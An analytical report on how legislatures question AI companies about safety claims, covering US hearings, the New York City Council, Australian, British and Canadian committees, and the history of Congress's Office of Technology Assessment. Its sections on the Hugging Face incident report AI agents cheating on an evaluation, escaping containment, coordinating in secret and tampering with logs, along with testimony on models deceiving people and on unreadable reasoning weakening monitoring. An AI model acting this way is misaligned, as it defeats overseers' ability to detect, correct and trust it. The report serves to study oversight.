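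The hearing's purpose explains a lot of this. Its chair, Ted Cruz, used his opening statement to attack colleagues who wanted a testing regime. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), a memo by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, groups the discussion under nine subjects, from export controls to wireless connectivity. Model testing isn't one of them, although it could have come up under regulatory standards. Altman also gave senators little to test, because his opening statement made no claim about the safety of OpenAI's models. He set aside his prepared remarks to talk about learning to program in an attic in St Louis.

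Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* calls Congress's new interest in advanced AI more grounded than that of spring 2023, but acknowledges that this might be wishful thinking. The opening rounds of this hearing provide little evidence that the interest is more grounded.

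### Hearings with Anthropic and Google

A committee can't question a company that isn't at the hearing. The witnesses at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on 17 September 2025 were Samuel Hammond, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, and the president of a technology trade association, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). Hammond told members that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had recently testified that transformative AI could arrive by the end of 2026, but nobody from Anthropic was there for them to question about it.

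Hammond also cited a more easily checked figure from METR, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. The official record lists written follow-up questions to Turner Lee but doesn't print them. Anyone who judges Congress by its transcripts may therefore miss probing questions that members asked in writing.

Witnesses from two frontier developers appeared at the December hearing, where Magaziner asked his questions. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* notes that nobody put forward a concrete legislative proposal, so members didn't have to spend time on the wording of a bill. But floor votes interrupted the session for about 45 minutes before two of the four witnesses had spoken, and much of the questioning was about matters other than the developers' safety claims. Shri Thanedar asked about chip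 exports and immigrant employees, and LaMonica McIver asked about state laws, education and data centres.

Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the subcommittees, admitted at the start that many members "feel really unqualified to be in these discussions". Graham said Anthropic estimated that Claude had automated about 80 to 90 percent of the work in the spying campaign. Brecheen later repeated the figure as a fact, without mentioning that it was Anthropic's estimate, and asked Google how defenders could do the same. No member asked how Anthropic had arrived at the estimate or what it counted as work.

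Morgan Luttrell asked whether a person or a piece of software had found the attack. Graham said that automated detection had triggered a human investigation. Luttrell then asked what would happen when AI moved too fast for the people it still needed, and Graham replied that he was "enormously optimistic" about using AI for this. Luttrell did not ask for the basis of that optimism. He asked instead whether the attackers might still be hiding inside the program, and Graham had to repeat from his opening statement that nobody had broken into Anthropic.

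Google's claims got even less attention. The only member to mention its Gemini model during the hearing was Luttrell, who wanted to make sure he had the name right. Google said in written testimony, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), that an automated system constantly attacks Gemini in realistic ways to find weaknesses, and that the company trains the model on the results. The attacks include indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. These claims are specific enough to test, and a member could have asked how often such attacks still succeed and whether anyone outside Google has seen the figures.

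Nobody asked who had checked either company's claims. Near the end, Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, said that members sometimes fail to ask the right question and invited the witnesses to suggest it. Witnesses have no reason to suggest questions that would embarrass them, and none of the four did. Ogles then promised them access to Congress at any hour.

Ogles chaired another hearing on 4 June 2026. The witnesses included Sandra Joyce of Google and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which six large AI companies support. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the transcript. Joyce said that Google continuously improves its safeguards, but nobody can check that claim without a number or a date. Meserole said that the latest models' hacking abilities matched forecasts from more than a year earlier,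 and so should have surprised nobody. Members can check this by asking for the forecasts.

The most useful figure at the opening came from Jack Cable, a witness from outside the frontier companies who runs a software security firm. He said that only 6 percent of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed with its Mythos model had been fixed. Companies had repeatedly told Congress that AI would help defenders more than attackers if defenders could get the tools. Cable's figure suggests that finding flaws helps defenders much less when they can't fix them in time.

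The law firm Pillsbury thought policymakers were becoming more interested in practical questions, such as where models come from, what systems they can access and whether existing safeguards are sufficient. The question about safeguards comes close to addressing a safety claim, but a company can answer it without giving any results.

### The Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gave Congress something much more specific to ask about. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models had been trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

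At a Senate Commerce hearing the following week, Cantwell discussed the breach and the need for federal testing with Asad Ramzanali, a policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, the Senate Commerce Committee reported. The House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about escapes by the companies' AI agents and called for hearings, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

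A fuller account came at the end of August, when OpenAI published a technical report and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own analysis (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) covers both). Senators therefore had an outside account to compare with the company's by the time they held a hearing on the incident.

That hearing, titled "Rogue AI", took place on 30 September 2026 before a Homeland Security subcommittee. The subcommittee's chair, Hawley, had already opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. He said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation five days before the hearing and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's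 *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings do not replace public testimony.

The senators also lost the chance to ask about another change in OpenAI's position. Altman told the Senate that compulsory vetting would be disastrous. Sixteen months later, in September, the company said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

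Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the most detailed evidence. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, he wrote that he wanted policymakers to have "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done. He testified that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Painter as saying the break-in was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal.

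Hundreds of agents cooperated and concealed what they were doing, so a Senate committee needs to know why OpenAI's monitoring didn't stop them for days and whether the company can trust the logs it would show an investigator. If a single agent had escaped through a software flaw, a better barrier might have been enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told senators that the models involved had apparently gone through alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend, and had "reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations" (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). If so, OpenAI's own tests had not predicted the behaviour. This matters for many safety claims because developers cite such scores as evidence that a model is safe to use.

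Kokotajlo qualified his claim with "apparently" and didn't name the evaluations or give the scores. He had left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He also said there had been several such incidents, that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems, and that METR had been able to investigate only one of them. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers don't know how many incidents go unreported. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

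Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. He thought AI capabilities were improving faster than the tools to monitor them. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos was calmer about attacks on infrastructure, saying that AI so far mostly makes known methods faster and easier. He described an AI-assisted attack on a Mexican water utility that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

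### Gallego's exchange with Hobbhahn

Some senators feared that strict American rules would let China get ahead. In the best-reported exchange of the hearing, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. He then asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret.

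Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." The year before, researchers had studied an OpenAI model that did not reason entirely in English, and people could not fully understand its reasoning. Gallego asked how anyone could monitor or regulate such systems. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet. Developers could train other models to interpret the reasoning, but he called that "a very brittle solution".

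The exchange matters because many current models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they act. Developers and outside evaluators read it to find out what a model is trying to do. Any claim that a company would notice a model's bad intentions this way holds only if people can understand the reasoning.

Gallego followed up on the answer, and the answer included evidence. But he didn't name a claim by a company, and nobody from OpenAI was present to say how much of the model's reasoning was unreadable or whether later models were better. The evidence was also narrower than "Minus 12 months" suggests. One model with partly unreadable reasoning is a warning about monitoring, but it doesn't show that AI systems in general had stopped communicating in ways people understand. Even so, senators learned that a common safeguard had a weakness, which a company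 would have had little reason to mention.

### Why were some exchanges better than others?

A recent incident seems to have helped members test safety claims the most. With a date, a victim and a failed safeguard to ask about, they can ask why something took two weeks without knowing how to read an evaluation. Members had no such incident to discuss at the May 2025 hearing, and the first rounds of questions were about electricity, standards and exports. But an incident isn't enough by itself. All eight members who asked questions in December 2025 knew about the spying campaign, but only Magaziner and Luttrell asked how Anthropic had detected it.

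The choice of witness matters too. Graham runs the team that studies the misuse of Anthropic's models, so he could explain how the attackers had avoided detection. A chief executive may know fewer details and be more practiced at avoiding questions about them. In September 2026 the witnesses came from outside the frontier companies and wanted to talk about weaknesses in safeguards, which made Gallego's task much easier than Magaziner's. But outsiders can't answer for the company. Senators would probably have learned more from a panel with both Painter and someone from OpenAI's security team than from either alone.

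Staff preparation is harder to judge, because the public can't see who wrote a question. Magaziner referred to Graham's written testimony, so he or an aide had read it. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. The survey is ten years old and wasn't about AI, but it suggests that many offices would struggle to prepare a good follow-up question about an unfamiliar technology.

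Members' training explains less than one might expect about whether they test companies' claims. Magaziner described himself as a lay person. Thanedar, who has a doctorate in chemistry and founded several companies, spent his first round of questions on chip exports and immigration. Two members are too few to settle the matter, and Thanedar's doctorate is not in machine learning. Training would probably have helped most with the questions that nobody asked, such as how Anthropic reached its estimate of 80 to 90 percent.

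These explanations are hard to separate with so few hearings. The hearings that followed an incident also had more technical witnesses and a subject closer to safety, and their chairs chose the timing, witnesses and subject together.

### Do hearings need to test claims?

Members of Congress also use hearings to build support for bills. The day before the September session, Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. At the hearing, he argued that a company whose product shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room should pay for the damage. Blumenthal promoted another bill, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI. The hearing worked fairly well as a case for legislation, although most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

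Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody could prove that it had been careless. A senator drafting a bill needs to know this, but could learn it without asking about a company's tests.

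Putting statements on record is useful in itself. Because Altman proposed licensing in public in 2023, anyone could see in 2025 that his position had changed. Any member can now question OpenAI about Painter's figures. A public record is especially useful when the alternative is a promise. The day before the hearing, AI executives met President Trump behind closed doors and signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Kim told the hearing that Congress had to make sure such commitments were not "just empty declarations".

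However, a law can depend on claims that members haven't tested. Hobbhahn recommended that Congress require evaluations while a model is being developed and used inside the company. The proposal is reasonable, but Kokotajlo told the same senators that the agents behind the breach had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment evaluations. If those tests missed the problem, requiring more of the same kind could make a model look safer without making it safer. Before voting for such a requirement, a senator would need to know which evaluations OpenAI had used, what the scores were and who had run them. OpenAI could answer those questions in writing, even if Altman doesn't come.

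## What happened when other legislatures questioned AI companies?

Five days after the Senate hearing that Altman declined to attend, OpenAI sent a witness to a New York City Council hearing at City Hall. The council questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 5 October 2026, in its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022 (Stan, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, 2026). The city said it was the first such hearing in the nation or the world (CBS News, *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, 2026). This can only be true on a narrow definition, perhaps one limited to city councils, because national legislatures had been questioning AI companies for more than three years.

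Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who in December 2025 had answered the House's questions about the spying campaign. The other three witnesses worked on policy: Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations; Shane Cahill, Meta's director of AI policy and legislation; and Alice Friend, who directs AI policy at Google (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Only Graham's job involves examining models for dangerous abilities. A fifth company, SpaceXAI, did not attend despite a subpoena.

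The council also heard from three former employees. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and had left Anthropic the month before, testified voluntarily and in person. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena.

Council members had ten AI bills to consider. The lead bill would ban businesses from marketing, selling or deploying an AI system in the city unless a third party had validated it, and would require a human-operated "kill switch". Another would let New Yorkers sue when a company's weak safeguards lead to malicious behaviour. These bills gave the council a practical reason to ask what safeguards the companies had and who had checked them.

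### Menin's question about the worst case

*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". None of the four gave a number. BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* reports that Cahill had no precise quantifiable framework to hand, and that Menin called the inability to quantify the risk "troubling at best".

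Dwyer admitted not knowing the chance of catastrophe, and said it didn't matter whether it was 1, 10 or 20 percent because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer added that companies should not train a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that they can keep it under human control. Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage didn't matter and that OpenAI's commitment to safety did.

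Menin's request has respectable precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Engineers estimate the figure for a particular plant partly from how often its pumps, valves and generators fail, and inspectors can check those rates even if no core is ever damaged. There is no agreed way to make a similar estimate for losing control of an AI system, so any number a company gave Menin would have been mostly somebody's judgement.

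Such a risk estimate is very hard to check afterwards. Suppose one company puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another at 10 percent. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 95 percent if the first company is right and 59 percent if the second is, so five years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

In the part of the question that Izaguirre quotes, Menin also didn't specify what counts as a catastrophe, what period the answer should cover, or whether the companies should answer for their own models or for the whole industry. Two companies could therefore give very different numbers without disagreeing about any fact.

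The former employees' estimates have the same problem. Coxon thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" on the current path, while Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. They may disagree about the technology or have different events or periods in mind. Senators got the same kind of answers when Schumer asked for probabilities of doom at the 2023 forum.

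Still, Dwyer's reply is inconsistent. If even a 1 percent risk is unacceptable, OpenAI needs good reason to believe that its own models pose less risk than that. If it has no idea what the number is, it can't know that continuing is acceptable. Menin could have shown this without an exact figure by asking whether OpenAI believed the risk was below 1 percent and, if so, why.

### What could Menin have asked next?

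The standard Dwyer had offered, an extremely strong case for human control, is much easier to question than a probability. It sounds like what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. If OpenAI has a written safety case for each model it trains, somebody could read it.

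| Possible follow-up to Dwyer | What a useful answer would contain |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI have an extremely strong case for GPT-5.6 before training it? | A dated document, or an acknowledgement that there wasn't one |
| Who outside the company has read it? | Names, what evidence they saw and where they disagreed |
| What would count as losing control? | A definition that makes clear whether the July escape qualifies |
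| How long can an agent act outside its limits before staff notice? | Detection times from tests and from real incidents |
| What result would make OpenAI stop training a model? | A threshold, and any occasion when the company stopped or delayed |

The question about GPT-5.6 would have been the hardest to avoid. Agents built on that model breached Hugging Face in July, and Kokotajlo told the council that "it took days for OpenAI to find out". Either OpenAI had made an extremely strong case beforehand that was wrong or didn't cover what happened, or it had trained the model without meeting the standard that Dwyer was now recommending.

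OpenAI could reasonably have replied that staff eventually stopped the agents, so people never lost control in the sense Dwyer meant. It could also have said that the standard is for more capable future models. A member could then have asked how capable a model has to be before the standard applies, and whether OpenAI was already training one.

Council members could ask these questions without machine learning expertise, though they would need technical help to judge the document itself. They would at least learn from the answers whether the document existed, who had already seen it and what to request. The answers would also help them draft the lead bill, which has to specify what a third party should validate, whereas a figure of 5 percent would have been little use for that.

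In Izaguirre's account, Menin responded to Dwyer with criticism and asked no further question. Other members may have done better, since news reports quote only a few minutes of the hearing. The recording lasts 10 hours and 8 minutes and includes 106 speakers, according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a public collection by the civic technology group BetaNYC.

### What else did the council hear?

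Coxon told members that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. He had left only weeks earlier, so his account was recent, though he was also campaigning for regulation. A member could test his claim by asking Graham what share of Anthropic's AI-written code a person reads before the company uses it, whether that share has fallen, and how many serious faults the reviewers missed.

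Stan reports that Turner described trying to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. Turner had sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight measures. By Turner's account, Google signed before its senior policy staff had finished reading it. Friend would have been the obvious person to ask whether events happened in that order and which of the measures ended up in the contract.

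Kokotajlo said the companies' ability to spot misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, was poor and getting worse. He said some of their fixes might turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later". A claim about a general decline is harder to test, but members could ask each company for the results of the same detection test on its last three models.

Graham welcomed "smart regulation" and said companies had to work relentlessly on the science of reducing the risks, but no one could use records to disprove either statement.

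Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected public advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would push back against hardest, and why. His office's *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (2026) prints the question without an answer, and adds that the question implies lawmakers should aim for that level of regulation. That doesn't follow, because a company may resist a badly designed rule as well as one that would cost it money. But the question is a clever way to learn where a company's interests lie, and the answer would help members judge the rest of the testimony.

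In October 2024, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked Bryan Lozano of the industry group Tech:NYC what kinds of reporting companies would accept for AI tools that the city uses. Lozano had no formal framework ready and promised to consult the group's members and send feedback, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member inquires about tech company reporting thresholds* (2024). Cahill gave Menin much the same reply two years later. A witness may really not know the answer at the hearing, so a committee needs to set a deadline for a written one.

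State legislatures question the industry too, but their published records don't always make the questions easy to find. The New York State Senate (2026) reported on a hearing about AI risks that it held that January. The report summarises each of the six panels and then gives each witness's feedback, so readers can easily find what people recommended. They have to watch the recording to learn whether a senator challenged a claim. Senator Gonzalez, who chaired the hearing, emphasised that all the witnesses agreed AI could and should benefit society with the right guardrails. That agreement doesn't cover most of what a frontier developer and its critics would argue about.

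### Meta's changed answer in Australia

The clearest case of legislators getting a company to correct itself comes from Australia, and it did not involve catastrophic risk. On 11 September 2024, a Senate committee on the adoption of AI questioned Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director. The committee's chair, Labor senator Tony Sheldon, asked whether Meta had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to train its AI, and Claybaugh denied it.

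David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, didn't accept the denial. He told Claybaugh that Meta had collected every public photo and piece of text on Facebook and Instagram since 2007, unless the user had deliberately made it private, and Claybaugh answered, "Correct."

Shoebridge's question described the practice precisely and accounted for the exception Meta might have relied on, so Claybaugh could no longer deny the general charge while leaving the details vague. Sheldon then asked about children. Meta said it didn't use the accounts of people under 18, but Claybaugh conceded that it collected pictures of children that their parents had posted publicly.

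The senators needed very little technical knowledge, since anyone who uses Facebook knows the difference between a public post and a private one. They lacked access to Meta's records, but they got the fact they wanted by asking a precise question of someone who knew the answer. The same technique would probably work less well on a claim about loss of control, because the company's own staff may not know the answer.

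With the same powers and in the same inquiry, the senators got a clear admission from one company and very little from the others. When the committee reported that November, Sheldon complained that Amazon and Google had also dodged questions about using customers' data for AI.

Australian committees also let a witness who can't answer immediately take a question "on notice", which means replying in writing later, and they normally publish the reply. If Cahill had told an Australian committee that he didn't have a framework in front of him, a senator would probably have asked him to take the question on notice. His written answer might still have been evasive, but it would have been on the public record under the company's name.

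### British committees

The British Parliament came close to testing an important safety claim in 2024, though it put the question to the government. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the government announced that leading developers would let it test their models before release. In its final report on AI governance, published in May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned that the country's AI safety institute had been unable to access some of those models. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish the developer's reasons.

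This covers a named claim, the evidence for it and who checked it. But the committee had no time to follow up, because Parliament dissolved for a general election two days after the report came out. A new committee can take up its predecessor's questions, but new members bring their own priorities and have to learn the subject.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google DeepMind, organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused the company of breaking its international safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety testing. They asked which government bodies and other outsiders had tested the model, and when. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The signatories' questions were better than most questions at hearings, probably because campaigners who follow the subject closely had helped to write them.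 But a company can answer a letter with a press statement, and the signatories then can't ask a witness follow-up questions.

OpenAI told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in written evidence to an inquiry on large language models, that it would be "impossible" to train today's leading models without copyrighted material. The committee's report of February 2024 objected mainly on grounds of fairness, arguing that companies shouldn't use creators' work commercially without permission or payment. Testing OpenAI's factual claim would require a different question, such as how much worse a model performs if the developer trains it only on licensed and public-domain text. OpenAI could have measured this, though its claim may well have been right.

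British committees can also appoint specialist advisers to help them prepare. Even with good advice, they depend on the company sending a witness who knows the answers to their questions.

### Canada and the European Parliament

In February 2024 the Canadian House of Commons industry committee questioned Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, mainly about the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and in particular how broadly it should define "high-impact" systems. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, so the detailed answers about its definitions soon lost much of their value. Answers about how the companies tested their models might have stayed useful somewhat longer.

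The best example of a format that prevents follow-ups is the European Parliament's May 2018 meeting with Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's use of personal data, although it predates frontier models. The Parliament's political leaders all asked their questions before Zuckerberg replied, so he could choose which points to address and at what length. Several leaders complained that he had ignored their questions, and Facebook sent written answers afterwards.

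Zuckerberg's meeting was unusual, but the Parliament's committees often use a milder version of the same format. Members speak for a minute or two each, and the chair may collect several questions before asking the guest to respond. This lets more members and more countries take part, which matters in a parliament with over 700 members. But a member who gets a vague answer may have to wait for another turn to follow up, or may not get one.

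### Do longer rounds and cross-party committees help?

Longer question time and less partisanship could plausibly help legislators test companies' safety claims, but these cases give only limited support for that. A member with fifteen minutes can spend three of them on one evasive answer, and a member who doesn't have to attack the other party can build on a colleague's question.

Canadian committees include several parties, but members usually get six minutes each in the first round and less after that, about the same as in Congress. New York's hearing lasted ten hours, but with 106 speakers, that came to less than six minutes each, including answers and any breaks. Democrats hold nearly all the council's seats, so members had little reason to fight along party lines, but the best-known question of the day was still one the companies couldn't usefully answer.

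In Australia, cooperation between members seems to have mattered more than how long each had to speak. Sheldon got a denial, and Shoebridge, from a different party, asked again more precisely. Members of Congress could follow up on each other's questions within five-minute rounds if they agreed to beforehand, but the House members who questioned Graham in December 2025 mostly changed the subject when their turn came.

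All of this evidence is anecdotal. Journalists reported the Australian exchange because the witness reversed an answer, and they rarely cover the many long, polite rounds of questions in which a witness concedes nothing. Nobody seems to have counted how often members of different legislatures ask testing questions, or compared those counts with how long each member had to speak.

BetaNYC publishes a table of all 830 speaker turns from New York with their times, so two people could, with fairly little work, independently score every question to a company witness on the four marks of a testing question. They could then score a sample of sessions in Canberra, London and Washington the same way. They would have to compare questions on similar subjects, because it is much easier to get a definite answer from a witness about privacy settings than about whether a company can control its next model.

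## What did the US Congress's own technology office do, and what replaced it?

Congress no longer had an office devoted to technology when its members questioned Altman and Graham. It had created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The office's staff studied subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors, and told committees what a technology was likely to do and how Congress could respond.

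Congress wanted the office because the experts it heard from usually had a stake in the answer. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, quotes Senator Edward Bartlett's complaint in 1963 that committees relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money". He meant people with government programmes to promote. Committees now rely on AI companies in much the same way, but they have less leverage because OpenAI doesn't need Congress's money to train its next model, whereas Congress can refuse to pay for a government programme.

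### How the office worked

Committee chairs requested most studies, either on their own or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The office's board and its director could also start one, but an ordinary member of Congress couldn't.

The board then decided whether to approve the request. It had three Democrats and three Republicans from each chamber, so neither party could approve a study alone. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years.

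Once the board had approved a study, the staff set up an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, including people who disagreed with each other. They also hired contractors and held workshops. Peter Blair, who worked at the office from 1983 to 1996, later told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the office recruited staff to suit each study and had outside experts review its work (transcript in *Experts Needed*, 2020).

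The finished report set out Congress's options and the likely effects of each, but didn't recommend one. For example, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, staff wrote a report on air pollution during the Clean Air Act debates of the 1980s and 1990s and used their modelling skills to help two committees understand what different provisions would do. A similar report on AI might explain what would happen if Congress left testing to developers, required outside evaluators to do it, or assigned it to a government agency. Members would still have to decide how much risk to accept, because that isn't a technical question.

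The office published about 750 documents, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) gives their average length as 100 to 300 pages. The office's last full budget, for the 1995 fiscal year, was $22 million, or $21.3 million after Congress took some of it back. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) compared this with a budget of $2.4 billion for the whole legislative branch, which makes the office's share slightly less than 1 percent. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143.

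### The missile defence paper of 1984

The office took years to earn a reputation for independence. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, a New York Times columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. Some board members had their own aides working in the office. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to keep the office out of partisan fights, according to Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists.

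The biggest test of this independence came in 1984, when the office published a background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's proposed defence against nuclear missiles, which would partly use weapons in space. Carter, who had seen classified studies, concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base national policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, and the office refused.

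The refusal shows that the office could stand up to a much larger organisation with more money and more secrets, though it doesn't show that Carter was right. Carter's access to classified studies was also important, because someone who had read only the Pentagon's public statements could have doubted them but not checked them against the evidence. For a study of frontier AI, the equivalent would be access to a developer's unpublished test results.

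The paper also turned some people against the office. Granger Morgan, who had worked there, told Duffany that the office's work on missile defence was part of the reason it got into trouble. At the House hearing in December 2019, 35 years after the dispute, Representative Bill Posey quoted a Heritage Foundation report alleging that the paper had compromised national security by revealing defence information. But the dispute can't fully explain the closure, because Congress kept funding the office for another eleven years, and a 1988 Associated Press headline called it a "nonpartisan player".

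### Why did Congress close the office?

House and Senate negotiators agreed on 27 July 1995 to end the office, Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. Republicans had won both chambers the previous November and wanted to shrink the government, including Congress. Morgan wrote at the time that the office was small and "got lost in the dust" of the rush to downsize. Moran (2026) gives a more hostile account in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, writing that Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, struck a blow for "ignorance, bias, and deference to private industry".

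Republican cost-cutting is a good explanation for the timing of the closure, but not for why Congress chose this office. Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the legislative budget, and closing the office would save only about a ninth of that. They also proposed cutting the General Accounting Office by 25 percent and Senate committee staff by 15 percent, but not abolishing either. Republicans were also divided, with Senators Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley testifying in support of the office.

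Some doubts about the office were also much older than Gingrich's majority. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the office's budget, said he was "frankly, troubled" by it. His colleagues kept asking whether it duplicated other agencies' work, and critics said in 1995 that it did.

Later events count against that charge. Blair told the 2019 hearing that congressional requests to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, doubled after the closure but returned to their usual trend a year later. The Congressional Research Service never attempted the same kind of analysis, and the auditors at the General Accounting Office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), began only in 2002. Blair was defending a former employer and worked for the Academies by then. But Congress would hardly have needed to ask the auditors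 to learn the office's job if other agencies had already been doing it.

Critics also thought the office was too slow, because defining a question, consulting experts and publishing a report took longer than Congress could wait. Such delays matter less when members argue about a law for a decade, as they did over clean air, but they would matter a great deal for AI because developers replace their models so quickly.

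Goldman attributes the office's closure to how few members used it, and the rules for requesting a study support this. Members who didn't chair a committee or sit on the board couldn't request one directly, so they had little reason to miss the office when it closed. The GAO and the Congressional Research Service served many more members and survived, although by 2015 the GAO had lost nearly 35 percent of its staff and the Research Service more than 27 percent, according to the Brennan Center.

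The office probably closed because it was little used and Republicans had won the majority. Few members would fight for an office they couldn't use, so a majority that wanted to abolish an agency could do so with little political risk. Neither cause seems sufficient alone, since Congress had kept the office open despite Sasser's doubts, and Republicans kept much more expensive agencies. If this is right, a new office could produce excellent reports and still close unless ordinary members found it useful.

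### The GAO's technology team

Congress still has technology advisers, and more of them than campaigners for a new office sometimes imply. The GAO, which mainly audits federal programmes, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a separate team for science, technology assessment and analytics. The team grew from 49 people at the start to more than 70 by the end of 2019, 129 in 2022 and 157 in August 2023. That is more than the old office's permanent staff, though the old office also used many contractors.

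The GAO said in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019. Its early work on AI covered drug development and deepfake videos. For an October 2024 assessment of generative AI, it interviewed leading developers about how they train and test their models. It also writes short explainers, including a two-page one on AI agents that came out ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An aide could learn from it what an agent is and what might go wrong, but it wouldn't help much in judging whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate.

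In 2019 Blair said the team fell short of the old office in three ways: it used fewer outside experts, relied mostly on internal review, and did most of its assessments without a formal committee request. The team was less than a year old then, so these criticisms may be out of date. It had already begun including policy options in its reports, as the old office did.

A more lasting worry is that auditors look for past mistakes, while technology assessors have to look ahead. Michael McCord, who had helped review Congress's technical advice that year, said people might not speak openly to someone who could later criticise them in an audit. Tim Persons, who led the GAO's team, replied that the GAO had been doing this kind of forward-looking work for almost two decades.

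On frontier AI, the GAO may be limited more by its legal powers than by its auditors' habits. It has a right to see most of a federal agency's records, but generally not a private company's. Its analysts could read Anthropic's redacted risk report more expertly than a congressional aide could, but they couldn't insist on seeing the redacted parts.

### The Congressional Research Service

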